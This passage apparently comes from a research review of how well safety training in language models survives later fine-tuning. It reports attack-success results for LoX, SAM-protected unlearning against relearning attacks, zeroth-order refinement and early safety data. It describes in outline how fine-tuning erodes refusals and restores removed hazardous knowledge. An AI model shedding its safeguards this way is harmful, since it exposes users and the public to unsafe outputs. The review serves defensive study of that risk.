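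| Model | Safety examples | Mathematics | General instructions | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 22,500 | 47 → 13 | 69 → 56 | 69 → 81 |
| LLaMA-2 | 65,600 | 11 → 0 | 32 → 9 | 84 → 42 |
| Mistral | 22,500 | 12 → 10 | 80 → 77 | 48 → 16 |
| Mistral | 65,600 | 22 → 10 | 69 → 66 | 37 → 3 |

Without LoX, the larger safety dataset did better in four of the six comparisons. On mathematics it helped LLaMA-2 but not Mistral. The paper gives two sets of results for LLaMA-2 on mathematics, 33 and 15 per cent in one experiment and 47 and 11 per cent in the other. The larger dataset did better in both, but the results differ too much for the exact figures to be relied on. Given these findings and the mixed results of Guo and colleagues, adding safety data is a reasonable precaution but does not dependably protect a model.

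LoX lowered attack success in 11 of the 12 comparisons and reduced accuracy on mathematics by at most about one percentage point. But strengthening the safety change too much made models produce nonsense, and LoX gave no advantage at the highest fine-tuning learning rate tested on mathematics.

Perin and colleagues also mapped attack success around the LLaMA-2 model trained with 65,600 safety examples. The original model sat in a narrow basin of low attack success, close to unsafe weights. LoX moved it to a flatter area further from the basin's edge, and the same kind of fine-tuning then did less damage. This is fairly good evidence that a model's distance from that edge affects the average shift under fine-tuning, although LoX also changes the model in other ways. The result is not evidence about instability during pretraining, because LoX acts on a model that has already finished training.

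### Training for flatness

SAM can also protect unlearning, a kind of safety training in which a developer trains a model to lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. Unlearning can be fragile. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model with a leading unlearning method, but training the model for one pass on a few dozen of the removed examples brought the harmful answers back.

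Unlearning usually minimises a forget loss, which is low when the unwanted knowledge is gone, plus a retain loss that protects other abilities. Fan and colleagues apply SAM only to the forget loss, so that the worst nearby weights represent what a later relearning attempt might reach. When SAM searches within a small distance ρ, this is about the same as adding ρ times the length of the forget loss's gradient to that loss. Training therefore favours weights where the forget loss is low and nearly flat, so a small change in any direction does little to restore the knowledge. Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning on two benchmarks, and that other smoothing methods, such as averaging the weights over training, also helped. SAM considers only changes no longer than ρ, so its protection could weaken when later training moves the weights further. The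 fading benefit of ASAM in the Qwen models fits this. Attack success with ASAM rose from 19–33 per cent after 100 instructions to 34–60 per cent after 5,000.

Zeroth-order refinement also aims at flatness, but it doesn't calculate gradients directly. It measures the loss on either side of the current weights, in a random direction v, and estimates the gradient as

[ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / 2β × v

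In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use ordinary gradients for the main safety training and then add a small number of zeroth-order steps, which are too slow to use throughout. They apply these steps only to the layers where noise or rounding damages safety most. Averaged over many random directions, the steps lower the typical loss of the surrounding weights rather than the loss at one point.

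Liu, Wu and colleagues measure fragility as the average loss after random noise minus the loss without it. In a quadratic bowl this gap is the same everywhere, so refinement can help only where the curvature varies. They prove that when ordinary training has reached a point with zero gradient, but the smoothed loss (the loss averaged over noise) still slopes, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap. They also report improvements in experiments. The method is designed for weight noise, disturbances to the network's internal activity and quantisation, rather than for later fine-tuning. In the study by Watts and colleagues, the pretraining settings that made models more tolerant of noise also reduced forgetting, so the two kinds of robustness can occur together. But because of the narrow directions that Yang and colleagues found, tolerance of random noise is not enough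 to show that refusals will survive fine-tuning.

### Safety data earlier in training

Developers can also introduce the relevant data before the usual safety stage. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, extra safety text limited the later fall in refusals, though this effect did not show up in the safety test before DPO. Early exposure to music data also reduced later forgetting.

These two results are fair evidence for adding safety data early, but they don't show that doing so widens the safety basin. In the theory behind the music experiment, the benefit comes from the features that a network learns early, and those features could make refusals last longer even if the curvature around the finished model stayed the same.

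### Pretraining stability and lasting safety

None of these studies varied how close the base model was to an instability boundary during pretraining, so the claim that more stable pretraining leads to longer-lasting safety is an inference. It assumes that pretraining settings change the geometry of the base model, which the experiments on learning rates and decay support. It also assumes that this difference survives safety training and affects refusals, which remains untested.

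Safety training may hide the difference. Yano and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining made the Hessian trace two to three times as large, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training changed the sharpness of refusals about a hundredfold. The two measurements concern different losses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safety training could outweigh the effect of pretraining.

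However, safety training does not erase every difference between base models. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining seed still influences which jailbreaks work on a model after safety training. Peng and colleagues found that small random weight changes can stop many jailbreaks from working, so these weaknesses depend on fine details of the weights. No experiment has yet connected them to an instability boundary.
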